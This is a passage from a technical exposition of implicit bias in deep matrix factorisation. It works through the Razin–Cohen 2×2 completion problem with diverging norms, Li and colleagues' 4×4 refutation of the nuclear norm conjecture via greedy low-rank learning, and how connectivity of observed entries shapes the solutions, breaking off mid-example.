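Integrating both sides gives σ₂ as a function of σ₁, whatever the speed of training.

| Layers | σ₂ as a function of σ₁ | σ₂ when σ₁ = 1 | Effective rank at that point | Upper limit of σ₂ as σ₁ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
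| 1 | 0.0005 + σ₁/2 | 0.50 | 1.89 | none |
| 2 | √(0.001σ₁) | 0.032 | 1.15 | none |
| 3 | (5 + ½σ₁^(−1/3))^(−3) | 0.0060 | 1.04 | 0.008 |
| 4 | (15.8 + ½σ₁^(−1/2))^(−2) | 0.0038 | 1.02 | 0.004 |

With one layer, σ₂ grows half as fast as σ₁. With two, it grows like the square root of σ₁. With three or more, it levels off at a fixed multiple of its starting value, which is eight for three layers, four for four layers, and approaches 2 as the number of layers grows. Most of the change in σ₂ therefore comes from adding the second and third layers, which is consistent with the nearly identical results for depths three and four in the completion experiments.

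The fixed-vector assumption holds exactly in some cases. One example is A = diag(2, 1) with y = 3 and a starting product of 0.001·I. W stays diagonal, so its singular vectors stay fixed, and the gradient for the second entry is half that for the first. Here y is large enough that σ₁ passes 1 at all four depths, and the table then gives the correct σ₂.

A head start can produce a gap between two singular values even if the gradient pushes both equally. Suppose σ₁ starts at 0.002 and σ₂ at 0.001. When σ₁ reaches 1, σ₂ is about 1.0 with one layer, 0.50 with two, 0.035 with three and 0.0095 with four. Two layers preserve the initial ratio of σ₁ to σ₂, and more layers increase it. If the two values start equal and receive equal pushes, they remain equal at every depth.

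The example may also explain why halving α changed only the two-layer results. Halving every factor divides the initial product by 4 with two layers and by 8 with three. In the example with unequal pushes, the two-layer σ₂ falls from 0.032 to 0.016, and the effective rank from 1.15 to 1.08. With three layers, σ₂ falls from 0.0060 to 0.0009, but the effective rank drops only from 1.04 to 1.01. In their study of greedy low-rank learning, Li and colleagues proved a related result, that the early path of training depends much less on the initialisation scale when there are three or more layers.

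A single measurement cannot show whether depth favours low rank over low nuclear norm. For A = diag(2, 1), the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank one. By the theorem for commuting measurements, this solution is the limit at every depth of two or more.

### From growth rates to the final rank

The equation for σ̇_r is exact under its assumptions, but it compares depths only at a shared W. If a two-layer and a three-layer product are equal at some moment, they have the same a_r, and the growth rates of their singular values differ only in the multiplier L·σ_r^(2 − 2/L). As the products move apart, their errors and singular vectors differ, and so do their values of a_r. A small singular value in the deeper product could later have a larger a_r and catch up.

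The single-measurement calculation avoids this problem by assuming that the singular vectors stay fixed after some time. With several measurements that don't commute, the gradient changes direction as training fits some of them before others, and the singular vectors of W generally rotate with it. Shin and Yun therefore call the claim that depth widens the gap between any two singular values "not fully formal".

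Slow growth near zero also does not guarantee a small final value. When the target is fully observed, even the slowest singular values eventually reach their full size. A low-rank result requires the loss to reach zero before the remaining singular values have grown, which depends on the measurements as well as the growth equation. No theorem in the 2019 paper by Arora and colleagues gives the rank of the final matrix for general data.

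Proofs for three or more layers still cover only special cases. For targets that are not fully observed, the 2021 analysis by Chou and colleagues offers only numerical evidence. According to the 2026 survey by Chou and colleagues, extending the RIP-based recovery theorems from two layers to three or more is an open problem. Shin and Yun proved that, for one family of starting weights, depth produces nearly rank-one solutions when the observed entries form equal blocks along the diagonal.

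## A 2×2 completion problem in which every norm grows without bound

Arora and colleagues hypothesised that for every norm, and at every depth of two or more, there is a completion problem in which gradient descent from a small start does not minimise that norm. In 2020 Razin and Cohen proved something stronger with a single 2 × 2 problem. If the product matrix starts balanced and with a positive determinant, all of its norms grow towards infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the matrix approaches rank one.

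### Small norm and low rank in opposite directions

The problem has three known entries and one missing entry, x:

W = [x, 1; 1, 0].

Every completion has determinant x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1 and therefore rank 2, whereas in the table of film ratings one value of x gave a rank-one matrix.

The two singular values multiply to 1, the absolute value of the determinant, and their squares add up to x² + 2. It follows that σ₁ − σ₂ = |x|, which gives

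σ₁ = (|x| + √(x² + 4))/2 and σ₂ = 1/σ₁.

For any p > 0, the sum σ₁^p + σ₁^(−p) is smallest at σ₁ = 1 and increases as σ₁ grows beyond 1. So x = 0 minimises every Schatten norm and quasi-norm, including the largest singular value (the case p = ∞). The Frobenius distance from W to the nearest rank-one matrix is σ₂, which shrinks roughly like 1/|x| as |x| grows.

| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Schatten-½ | Effective rank | Distance to rank one |
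|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 4.24 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.10 | 10.20 | 12.20 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 100.02 | 102.02 | 1.001 | 0.01 |

Norms outside the Schatten family can have their minimum at another value of x, but that value is always finite because every norm tends to infinity as |x| does. Minimising a norm therefore keeps x bounded, whereas making the effective rank as low as possible requires |x| to grow without bound. Training the matrix directly from zero leaves x at 0.

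### The determinant keeps its sign

The proof concerns gradient flow from a balanced start, at any depth L ≥ 2. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the growth equation for each singular value gives

d/dt ln|det W| = Σ_r L σ_r^(1 − 2/L) a_r.

The exponent 1 − 2/L is never negative, so the right side stays finite as long as W does. With two layers, the right side is at most 4√ℓ in absolute value, and the loss ℓ only falls during training. The logarithm therefore cannot reach minus infinity in finite time, so the determinant cannot reach zero. The determinant changes continuously, so it keeps its initial sign.

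Suppose that this sign is positive. All exact solutions have determinant −1, so W can approach them only by a route on which the determinant stays above zero. A positive determinant means

x·w₂₂ > w₁₂·w₂₁.

As training fits the data, w₁₂ and w₂₁ approach 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0. The product on the left must stay above a number close to 1 although one of its factors is vanishing, so the other factor has to grow. With the loss ½ Σ (error)², no known entry can be off by more than √(2ℓ). For ℓ < ½, this gives

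|x| > (1 − √(2ℓ))²/√(2ℓ) > 1/√(2ℓ) − 2.

At a loss of 0.00005, for instance, every known entry is within 0.01 of its target, and |x| must exceed 0.99²/0.01 ≈ 98. The matrix [101, 1; 1, 0.01] has this loss and a determinant of 0.01. Its nuclear norm is about 101, compared with 2 for the completion with x = 0, and its effective rank is about 1.00001.

### The bounds on norms and rank

Razin and Cohen's theorem extends this estimate to every norm and quasi-norm. At each time t,

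‖W(t)‖ ≥ a/√ℓ(t) − b,

where a > 0 and b depend on the chosen norm but not on t. The extension takes one application of the triangle inequality. The matrix with x in the corner and zeros elsewhere has a norm proportional to |x|, and the other three entries stay bounded, so they can cancel only a bounded amount of it. A quasi-norm satisfies the inequality only up to a constant factor, which makes a smaller.

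They also prove that the effective rank exceeds 1 by at most a constant times √ℓ, and that the distance from W to the nearest rank-one matrix is at most a constant times √ℓ. The second bound follows from replacing w₂₂ by w₁₂w₂₁/x, which makes W a rank-one matrix. Once ℓ is below ½, the positive determinant places this new value between 0 and w₂₂, so the change is smaller than |w₂₂|, which is at most √(2ℓ). The smaller singular value is therefore below √(2ℓ), while the larger is at least about 1/√(2ℓ). Their ratio is at most of order ℓ, so the effective rank approaches 1 as ℓ goes to 0.

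All of these bounds depend on the loss, so they imply divergence only if the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss goes to zero for two layers when the product matrix starts at a small positive multiple of the identity. For other initialisations and for deeper factorisations, convergence to zero loss is an assumption.

### Which starts have a positive determinant

Changing the sign of one row of W changes the sign of its determinant. If the distribution of starting matrices is unaffected by this change, positive and negative determinants are equally likely. If the distribution is also continuous, the determinant is zero with probability zero, so the condition holds with probability one half. Symmetry between W and −W would not be enough, because a 2 × 2 matrix and its negative have the same determinant.

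The theorem does not cover the other half, where x can stay bounded. For example, the factors W₂ = αI and W₁ = α[0, 1; 1, 0] are balanced, and their product has a negative determinant. The gradient is always a multiple of [0, 1; 1, 0], so W stays a multiple of that matrix and converges to [0, 1; 1, 0]. This completion has x = 0 and minimises every Schatten norm. But x goes to infinity if training starts from W₂ = W₁ = αI, which is equally small and equally balanced.

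Balance is also essential, and a small start does not replace it. Suppose W₂ = αI and W₁ = 2αI, so that the product is 2α²I and its determinant is positive. While W is tiny, the factors act on the direction (1, −1) as two numbers that follow ẇ₂ = −w₁ and ẇ₁ = −w₂. The solution

w₂ = α(cosh t − 2 sinh t)

crosses zero at t ≈ 0.55, while w₁ stays positive. In the direction (1, 1), both numbers stay positive. The determinant therefore turns negative at about t = 0.55 however small α is, and from then on W can approach an exact solution with a finite x.

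The same linear approximation also applies to two small factors with independent random entries. For almost every such pair, if α is small enough, the determinant is negative by the time W reaches a noticeable size. The imbalance of the factors is of order α², which is negligible at the end of training but as large as the initial product. So for two layers, the probability of one half applies to balanced starts but not to the usual independent ones.

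### Experiments and the speed of divergence

Razin and Cohen ran gradient descent on this problem at several depths, from balanced and unbalanced random starts, and tracked the magnitude of the missing entry, |x|, as the loss fell. It grew while training fitted the other three entries. Balanced factors, smaller starting weights and smaller steps all made the growth clearer, but the largest difference was between two layers and three.

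The speed of the flow accounts for some of this difference. Start two layers at W₂ = W₁ = αI with a small α. W soon becomes nearly rank one, so write W ≈ uuᵀ with u = (p, q), where x ≈ p². The flow is then

ṗ = (1 − pq)q and q̇ = (1 − pq)p − q³.

Once p is large, q quickly settles where the two terms in its equation nearly cancel. Since q ≈ 1/p, this leaves an error 1 − pq of about 1/p⁴, so ṗ ≈ 1/p⁵ and

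x ≈ (6t)^(1/3).

With two layers, reaching 2x takes eight times as long as reaching x. With three layers, the same calculation gives x ≈ (8t)^(3/8), which is faster because the leading singular value grows at a rate proportional to a higher power of itself. Reaching x = 100 takes about 167,000 units of time with two layers and 27,000 with three. Reaching x = 700, where the loss is about 10⁻⁶, takes about 57 million and 5 million units. Runs of realistic length therefore show only the beginning of the divergence, particularly at depth two.

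Unbalanced initialisation probably also contributes. With two layers and independently initialised factors, both singular values of W grow at similar rates near zero, and the determinant has usually turned negative before W fits the data. With three layers, the larger singular value grows quickly while the other is still close to its initial size. W is then almost rank one when it begins to fit the data, and x can grow for a long time even if the determinant is negative.

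### A nonzero corner entry and larger matrices

The divergence might seem to depend on the exact zero in the corner, which real data would rarely contain. Razin and Cohen therefore prove a second theorem in which the known entry (2,2) is any number ε and the two off-diagonal entries are any nonzero numbers. When the off-diagonal entries are both 1 and the determinant starts positive, the lower bound on |x| changes from roughly 1/√(2ℓ) to roughly

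1/(|ε| + √(2ℓ)).

For ε ≠ 0 this no longer forces x to infinity, but in the limit of zero loss |x| must be at least 1/|ε|. With ε = 0.01, the smallest nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.01, while any zero-loss limit of the flow has x ≥ 100 and so a nuclear norm of at least 100.01. The gap grows without bound as ε approaches 0. This version also has an exact rank-one completion, at x = 1/ε, so norm and rank conflict even when a low-rank solution exists.

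Razin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), extends the problem to D × D matrices, where the determinant argument still works. For example, a 3 × 3 version can have a known 1 at position (3,3) and zeros in the other new positions. Every completion still has determinant −1, so a start with a positive determinant again drives x to infinity if the loss vanishes. W now approaches rank two instead of rank one. A rectangular matrix has no determinant, but the thesis describes a corresponding problem in which zeros fill all the new positions and only the entry (1,1) is missing. Fitting the known entries can also make the missing one grow in this case.

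### The nuclear norm conjecture

These theorems do not formally refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, which applies only if the limit of training exists and fits the data. When x diverges, the flow has no limit for any α. The conjecture also concerns W = UUᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues. Every completion of [x, 1; 1, 0] has one, so no matrix of the form UUᵀ fits the data.

The problem with ε > 0 does have completions without negative eigenvalues, namely those with x ≥ 1/ε. Among these, the rank-one completion x = 1/ε has the smallest nuclear norm, so minimising the norm also minimises the rank, and this case does not contradict the conjecture. A factorisation with two separate factors can be put in symmetric form by placing W in the off-diagonal block of a 4 × 4 matrix, but a balanced start then becomes a 4 × 4 matrix of rank two, so the conjecture, which requires a full-rank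 start, does not apply. Li and colleagues formally refuted the conjecture with a different completion problem in their work on greedy low-rank learning.

Razin and Cohen's result shows that no norm can explain the bias of matrix factorisation in general. Such a norm would have to be small at the solutions that training approaches, but in this problem every norm is large there. The argument holds at every depth from two upwards, so choosing a different norm for each depth does not help.

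The case that rank should replace norms is weaker. All completions of the original problem have rank 2, so rank does not distinguish between them. Only continuous measures such as effective rank do, and any other quantity that falls as |x| grows would fit the theorem equally well. Razin and Cohen therefore call rank minimisation a potentially more useful interpretation and leave a complete description open. The survey *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) takes the same cautious view that norms may be insufficient and that the known results do not necessarily contradict rank minimisation.

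Li and colleagues' theorem on convergence to a rank-one solution does not apply here, because it assumes that the limiting path of training stays bounded. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, note that many theories make a similar assumption, yet the bias persists in experiments where the factors grow without bound. In those runs, the factors develop low-rank structure by aligning with certain directions as they grow. Hou and colleagues propose the model UDVᵀ, where U and V have bounded norms and a diagonal matrix D carries the scale. In their experiments, this model reached exactly low-rank solutions where ordinary factorisation reached only approximately low-rank ones.

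Razin and Cohen also trained factorisations of tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices, to fill in missing entries, and gradient descent tended to find solutions of low tensor rank. Tensor factorisations correspond to a class of nonlinear networks called convolutional arithmetic circuits, so this is some evidence that a suitable notion of rank matters in nonlinear models too. But the evidence is experimental, and the theorems cover only products of matrices. Reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, raised this difference in scope as one of their concerns and suggested that a title about matrix problems would be more accurate than one about deep learning.

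## A 4×4 counterexample and the greedy low-rank learning theorem

In their 2020 paper on greedy low-rank learning, Li and colleagues refuted the nuclear norm conjecture with a symmetric 4 × 4 completion problem. It has three distinct known entries, repeated by symmetry, and question marks stand for the missing ones:

W = [?, ?, 1, R; ?, ?, R, ?; 1, R, ?, ?; R, ?, ?, ?].

Any R > 1 works, and they suggest R = 100. Two completions without negative eigenvalues are then

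W_norm = [100, 1, 1, 100; 1, 100, 100, 1; 1, 100, 100, 1; 100, 1, 1, 100]

and W_rank = uuᵀ with u = (1, 100, 1, 100).

W_norm has rank 2, since its first and last rows are equal and its middle two rows are equal. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 202 and 198, so its nuclear norm is 400. No positive semidefinite completion has a smaller nuclear norm. Any such completion W satisfies zᵀWz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Taking z = (1, 0, 0, −1) gives w₁₁ + w₄₄ ≥ 2w₁₄ = 200, and z = (0, 1, −1, 0) gives w₂₂ + w₃₃ ≥ 2w₂₃ = 200. The trace, which equals the nuclear norm for positive semidefinite matrices, is therefore at least 400.

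A rank-one completion uuᵀ needs u₁u₃ = 1, u₁u₄ = 100 and u₂u₃ = 100. This forces u = (a, 100a, 1/a, 100/a) for some nonzero a, so the trace, which equals the nuclear norm, is 10,001(a² + 1/a²). It is smallest at a = ±1, where it equals 20,002 and the completion is W_rank. Every rank-one completion therefore has a nuclear norm at least 50 times the minimum nuclear norm.

From any full-rank start αW_init, gradient flow on UUᵀ converges to W_rank as α → 0. This limit exists and fits the data, as the conjecture requires, but its nuclear norm is 20,002 instead of 400.

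### Why the flow ends at rank one

At W = 0, the negative gradient −G is the matrix of known entries, with zeros for the unknown entries. For R = 100, its eigenvalues are about 100.5, 99.5, −99.5 and −100.5. The leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.995, 1, 0.995), and power iteration turns a tiny W toward it.

A run that leaves zero exactly in this direction keeps the form W = uuᵀ with u = (x, y, x, y), and the flow reduces to

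ẋ = (1 − x²)x + (R − xy)y and ẏ = (R − xy)x.

The two derivatives are both zero only at (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The loss falls during the run, so the run cannot return to (0, 0). It also stays bounded. The falling loss keeps x and xy bounded, so |x| would have to be small if |y| became very large. But y² − x² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative when 0 < |x| < 1, so |y| cannot keep growing. The run therefore ends at (1, R) or (−1, −R), and both give W_rank.

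The two leading eigenvalues of −G differ by exactly 1, whatever R is. For R = 100 this gap is only 1 per cent of the larger eigenvalue, so the leading component of W outgrows the second very slowly. Suppose W starts at αI with α = 10⁻¹⁰. In the linear approximation near zero, its second eigenvalue is still about 80 per cent of the first when the first reaches 1. For the second to be only 1 per cent of the first at that point, α has to be about 10⁻²⁰¹. A numerical test with R = 100 and an ordinary small start would therefore not show the limiting behaviour.

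A smaller R makes the effect easier to reach. With R = 2 the two nuclear norms are 10 and 8, and α ≈ 10⁻⁵ gives the same separation.

### The greedy algorithm

Li and colleagues obtained this example from a general description of gradient flow with a vanishing start. They compare it with an algorithm that raises the rank one step at a time, which they call greedy low-rank learning. For a convex loss ℓ on symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, it works as follows:

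1. Start with W = 0 and a factor U that has no columns.
2. Compute the largest eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(W). If it is not positive, stop and return W.
3. Otherwise, take the corresponding unit eigenvector v and add the column √ε·v to U, with ε tiny.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it reaches a stationary point, set W = UUᵀ, and go back to step 2.

The test in step 2 detects a global minimum. At a stationary point GU = 0, so ⟨G, W⟩ = 0, and convexity gives ℓ(V) ≥ ℓ(W) + ⟨G, V⟩ for any matrix V. If neither G nor V has a negative eigenvalue, then ⟨G, V⟩ ≥ 0, so no such V has a lower loss than W.

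If −G has a positive eigenvalue λ with unit eigenvector v, adding εvvᵀ to W lowers the loss by about ελ. The new column must be non-zero because gradient descent never changes a column of zeros.

For the fully observed target diag(4, 2, 1), the algorithm stops at diag(4, 0, 0), then at diag(4, 2, 0), and finally at the target. Gradient flow from a small initialization nearly stops at the same points. In the 4 × 4 problem, the algorithm finishes at W_rank after one round.

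Older greedy methods choose new directions in the same way but retrain less. Rank-one matrix pursuit, for example, adjusts only the coefficients of the rank-one matrices it has already chosen. In the 4 × 4 problem, its first vector would stay proportional to (1, 0.995, 1, 0.995), whereas retraining the whole column turns it to (1, 100, 1, 100).

### One path away from an unstable point

The connection with gradient flow comes from a theorem about any smooth flow θ̇ = g(θ) with g(0) = 0. Near zero the flow is approximately linear, θ̇ ≈ Jθ. Suppose that the largest eigenvalue λ₁ of J is positive and strictly larger than the next one, λ₂, and write γ = λ₁ − λ₂. Let the starting point shrink to zero while a fixed positive fraction of its length stays in the leading direction. Li and colleagues proved that, after a suitable shift in time, all such runs converge to the same path. At any fixed time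 on this path, the error is at most a constant times

(size of the start)^(γ/(λ₁ + γ)).

Initialisations on the opposite side of zero follow a second path. In the limit, every initialisation with a nonzero component in the leading direction therefore follows one of these two paths.

The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Suppose a run starts at size α and grows to a size s that is still small. By then the components outside the leading direction have grown to about α(s/α)^(λ₂/λ₁), and the linear approximation has produced an error of order s². A larger s improves the relative alignment but makes the approximation worse. The two errors are equal when s = α^(γ/(λ₁ + γ)). As the run grows from s to ordinary size, the flow magnifies differences by a factor of about 1/s, so an error of order s² becomes an error of order s.

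For gradient flow on UUᵀ, let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of −∇ℓ(0). The linearised flow of W has eigenvalues μ_i + μ_j. The largest is 2μ₁ and the next is μ₁ + μ₂, so the gap is μ₁ − μ₂ and the error exponent becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)/(3μ₁ − μ₂). The opposite path is impossible because UUᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The one remaining path is that of the greedy algorithm's first round as ε shrinks to zero, and every matrix on it has rank at most one.

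This result holds at each fixed time along the path, but extending it to the endpoint requires further assumptions. Li and colleagues proved that if the path stays bounded, the loss is analytic and the path ends at a global minimum, then the endpoint of gradient flow converges to that same matrix as α shrinks to zero. Their proof uses the Łojasiewicz inequality for analytic functions, which bounds the norm of the gradient from below by a power of the excess loss. A run that comes close to the path's endpoint therefore cannot drift far from it towards another solution.

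The quadratic loss of matrix completion is analytic, so the first round requires an eigenvalue gap, a bounded path and a rank-one endpoint that fits the data. The 4 × 4 problem meets all these conditions.

### What the later rounds assume

With a square U and a convex loss, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, a point where the loss curves downward in some direction. From a random start, gradient flow converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. So if the first path ends at a matrix W₁ that is not a global minimum, the flow eventually leaves the neighbourhood of W₁ for any fixed α, but it leaves later when α is smaller.

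The path theorem applies again at W₁ and at each later stop W_r. If W_r is a local minimum among matrices of rank at most r, small changes within that set do not grow. Changes in new directions grow at rates μ_i + μ_j, where the μ's are now the eigenvalues of −∇ℓ(W_r). Growth is fastest along the leading eigenvector v, the direction in which the greedy algorithm adds its next column.

To chain the rounds together, Li and colleagues assume three things:

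- each round ends at a local minimum for its rank, not at a saddle;
- the leading eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(W_r) is unique at every stop;
- the flow approaches W_r with enough of the new direction already present. As α shrinks, the component along vvᵀ must remain a fixed fraction of the distance from W_r.

The last assumption is the hardest to check because it depends on what remains from earlier rounds. The component along vvᵀ is never negative, but it could shrink faster than the rest of the difference. Li and colleagues expect all three assumptions to hold for typical problems but do not prove it. However, the greedy description can fail when the observed entries are disconnected.

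The rounds after the first have proofs in more restricted settings. Jin and colleagues removed the alignment assumption for measurements that satisfy a strong form of RIP. Let μ_s now be the sth eigenvalue of the target. In the main growth stage of their proof, each step of size η multiplies the weakest of the first s directions of U by at least

1 + η(0.5μ_s + 0.5μ_{s+1}),

while the remaining part grows by a factor of at most

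1 + η(0.4μ_s + 0.6μ_{s+1}).

The gap between μ_s and μ_{s+1} thus keeps the remaining part small. The proof then compares the full run with a smaller one, whose factor has only s columns. The smaller run converges quickly once it is near the best rank-s solution, and for small enough α the full run stays close to the smaller run long enough to come near the same solution.

*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, for a fully observed matrix, gradient flow from a small initialisation passes close to the best approximation of each rank, even when the initialisation does not share the target's eigenvectors. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) also uses a closed-form solution, and extends the learning times from the aligned case to random initialisations as their scale goes to zero.

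*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures that, during training, a deep linear network first behaves like one with a single unit per hidden layer, then like one with two, and so on until it reaches a solution. According to the overview in *InRank* (2023), the 2021 paper proves only the rank-one case.

### Greedy search and minimum rank

A greedy search can finish at a higher rank than necessary because each round starts from the previous result and finds at best a local minimum at the current rank. A better matrix of the same rank may exist, but the algorithm never goes back to search for it. Since rank minimisation is NP-hard, no efficient method is likely to succeed on every problem.

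On the 3 × 3 problem that Arora and colleagues used to rule out the Schatten quasi-norms, the greedy algorithm returns a matrix of rank two, although the rank-one matrix uuᵀ with u = (1, 1, 0) also fits the data. The problem requires w₁₁ = w₂₂ and w₁₁ = w₃₃ + 1. At zero, the negative gradient −G is diag(1, 0, −1), so the first round grows only w₁₁ and stops at diag(½, 0, 0). There, −G is diag(0, ½, −½), so the second round adds w₂₂ and ends at diag(1, 1, 0), which fits the data.

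This example depends on exact zeros. The first round stops at a point that is a saddle even among rank-one matrices, and slightly perturbing the second coordinate would let that round reach the rank-one solution. A slight perturbation would not help if the point were a local minimum.

### Tests on 20 × 20 matrices

Li and colleagues compared gradient descent with the greedy algorithm on a symmetric 20 × 20 target of rank 3, with eigenvalues 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31. They revealed each symmetric pair of entries with probability 0.3. That gives about 63 of the 210 distinct entries, barely more than the 57 degrees of freedom of a symmetric matrix of this size and rank.

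The greedy algorithm recovered the target in three rounds. Two-layer gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting weights shrank, measured by the distance from each point of a run to the nearest point on the path, in 20 random runs at each scale. The runs also passed the same intermediate matrices of rank one and two. These results support the description of the later rounds in a completion problem where the alignment assumption has not been proved.

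Another test on the same target shows how slowly a random start aligns with the leading eigenvector. The test used a run from a start of size 10⁻⁴⁸ to compute a point on the limiting path, then measured how close runs from larger starts came to that point. Runs that started exactly along the leading eigenvector came orders of magnitude closer than runs from random full-rank starts.

The difference comes from the small gap between the two largest eigenvalues of −∇ℓ(0), which were 6.23 and 5.41. This gap makes the error exponent for a general start only about 0.06, so reducing the starting size from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵ lowers the error bound by a factor of 1.8. For an aligned start, the error is proportional to the starting size, so the same reduction lowers it by a factor of 10,000.

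Another experiment compared several methods when each entry was revealed with probability 0.25. The greedy algorithm recovered the target fully, while nuclear norm minimisation, rank-one matrix pursuit and gradient descent from a larger initialisation had difficulty. This sampling rate reveals about 52 distinct entries on average, too few to determine a rank-3 matrix, so the draw in this test was presumably favourable.

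### Three or more layers

The greedy algorithm has a deep version in which each round widens every layer by one unit, with small weights along the new direction. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first round of this version when L ≥ 3 and the factors start balanced with product αI. They also assume that the largest eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(0) is positive, unique and at least as large as any other in absolute value, but they think a better proof could drop the last condition. After a shift in time, the flow converges to a path of rank at most one as α shrinks. At each fixed time on this path, every eigenvalue of W except the largest is of order α.

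This is a much weaker dependence on α than with two layers. From the identity start, the linearised two-layer flow gives a second eigenvalue of about α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁) when the first reaches ordinary size. If μ₂ is close to μ₁, this power is close to zero, and shrinking α has little effect. For L ≥ 3, each eigenvalue near zero instead follows

σ_i^(−(L−2)/L) = α^(−(L−2)/L) − (L − 2)μ_i t.

The largest eigenvalue leaves the neighbourhood of zero when the right side for i = 1 is nearly zero. At that moment the others are about

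σ_i ≈ α(1 − μ_i/μ₁)^(−L/(L−2)).

A small gap makes the coefficient of α large, but the exponent of α stays at 1. The table gives the second eigenvalue of W when the first reaches 1, calculated from these linearised equations with the eigenvalues 6.23 and 5.41 from the 20 × 20 problem.

| Initial product | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³·I | 0.40 | 0.096 | 0.040 |
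| 10⁻⁶·I | 0.16 | 0.00036 | 0.000057 |
| 10⁻¹²·I | 0.026 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A two-layer product would have to start at about 10⁻²⁶ to match the three-layer value at α = 10⁻⁶. But the time the product spends near zero grows like α^(−1/3) with three layers, compared with ln(1/α) with two. For these eigenvalues and α = 10⁻¹², that time is about 2.2 units with two layers and 1,600 with three.

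Suppose the limiting path ends at a rank-one minimum, and suppose also that nearby rank-one matrices converge to that minimum at an exponential rate. Then the deep flow comes within a distance of order α of the minimum at some time.

Li and colleagues have only experimental evidence for the later rounds. On the 20 × 20 target, networks with three or four layers passed much closer to the intermediate low-rank matrices than two-layer networks did, and reached good solutions from initialisations as large as 10⁻³. Adding many more layers changes little, because the flow approaches a fixed limit as the number of layers L grows, if time is measured in units of 1/L. In their simulations, the curves for 16 or more layers were almost the same.

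Identity initialisation simplifies the proof because it keeps W diagonal in the linearised flow. For a general initialisation, the two-layer linearised flow still has the explicit solution U(t) = exp(−tG)U(0), where G is the gradient at zero, but no comparable formula is available for deeper products.

The conclusion can also fail, as Li and colleagues showed with a four-layer example. They took eigenvalues μ₁ = 2 and μ₂ = 0.9, and initialised the second diagonal entry of W at 16 times the first. Each diagonal entry takes a time proportional to 1/(μ_i √σ_i(0)) to grow away from zero. In units of √σ₁(0), the denominator is 2 for the first entry and 0.9 · √16 = 3.6 for the second, so the second entry grows sooner and W moves away from zero along the wrong eigenvector. Scaling down the whole initialisation doesn't change this order. With two layers, the first entry would always overtake the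 second from a small enough initialisation.

In simulations, random disturbances of relative size 10⁻⁵ were enough to turn the four-layer flow back toward the leading eigenvector. Li and colleagues therefore conjecture that such failures occur only for exceptional initialisations. They proved that any rank-one initialisation with a component along the leading eigenvector escapes toward that eigenvector, because the deep flow is then ordinary power iteration at a changing speed.

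*Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) proves convergence from small Gaussian initial factors, with high probability for complex weights and with probability close to one half for real ones. This convergence result does not settle whether the flow learns one rank at a time.

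## Which entries are observed: two-layer and deeper factorisations compared

The greedy description of two-layer training can fail when the observed entries split into groups that have no row or column in common. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, found that the presence or absence of such a split largely determines whether two-layer training ends at a solution with low rank, small nuclear norm or neither. It matters much less with three or more layers.

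### Connected observations

The observed entries of a matrix define a graph. It has one point for each row and each column that contains an observed entry, and a line joins row i to column j if entry (i, j) is observed. The observations are connected if one can get from any point to any other along these lines. Equivalently, one can get from any observed entry to any other by moving along rows and columns and turning only at observed entries.

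The three known ratings in the table of films are connected, because the 4 and the 3 belong to the same film and the 3 and the 5 to the same person. Without the 3, the other two ratings would be disconnected. The separate pieces of a disconnected graph are its components. A component is complete if the data include every entry where one of its rows crosses one of its columns.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with three matrices, each of which adds one observation to the one before:

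M₁ = [1, 2, ?; 3, ?, ?; ?, ?, 5],

M₂ = [1, 2, ?; 3, 4, ?; ?, ?, 5],

M₃ = [1, 2, ?; 3, 4, ?; 6, ?, 5].

In M₁ and M₂, the 5 shares no row or column with the other observed entries. In M₃, the 6 connects the 5 to the others. Two separate 3 × 3 factors were trained on each matrix from small random starts. The table gives the outcomes, with nuclear norms calculated in the limit as the starting values go to zero.

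| Matrix | Observations | Lowest possible rank | Rank reached | Nuclear norm reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | disconnected, one component incomplete | 1 | 2 | 12.07 (smallest possible: 10) |
| M₂ | disconnected, both components complete | 2 | 3 | 10.83 (the smallest possible) |
| M₃ | connected | 2 | 2 | above the smallest possible |

### Why disconnected entries train separately

Let a_i be row i of W₂ and b_j column j of W₁, so that w_ij = a_i · b_j. With r_ij for the error on entry (i, j), gradient flow reads

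ȧ_i = −Σ_j r_ij b_j and ḃ_j = −Σ_i r_ij a_i,

where the sums include only observed entries. A row and a column therefore affect each other directly only if a line joins them in the graph, and each component evolves as if the others did not exist.

A rank-one product requires all the vectors a_i and b_j to be parallel. Training from a small start can align the vectors within a component, but it has no means of aligning those of different components. Bai and colleagues show the consequence with

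[1, ?, 3; ?, 5, ?; 3, ?, 9].

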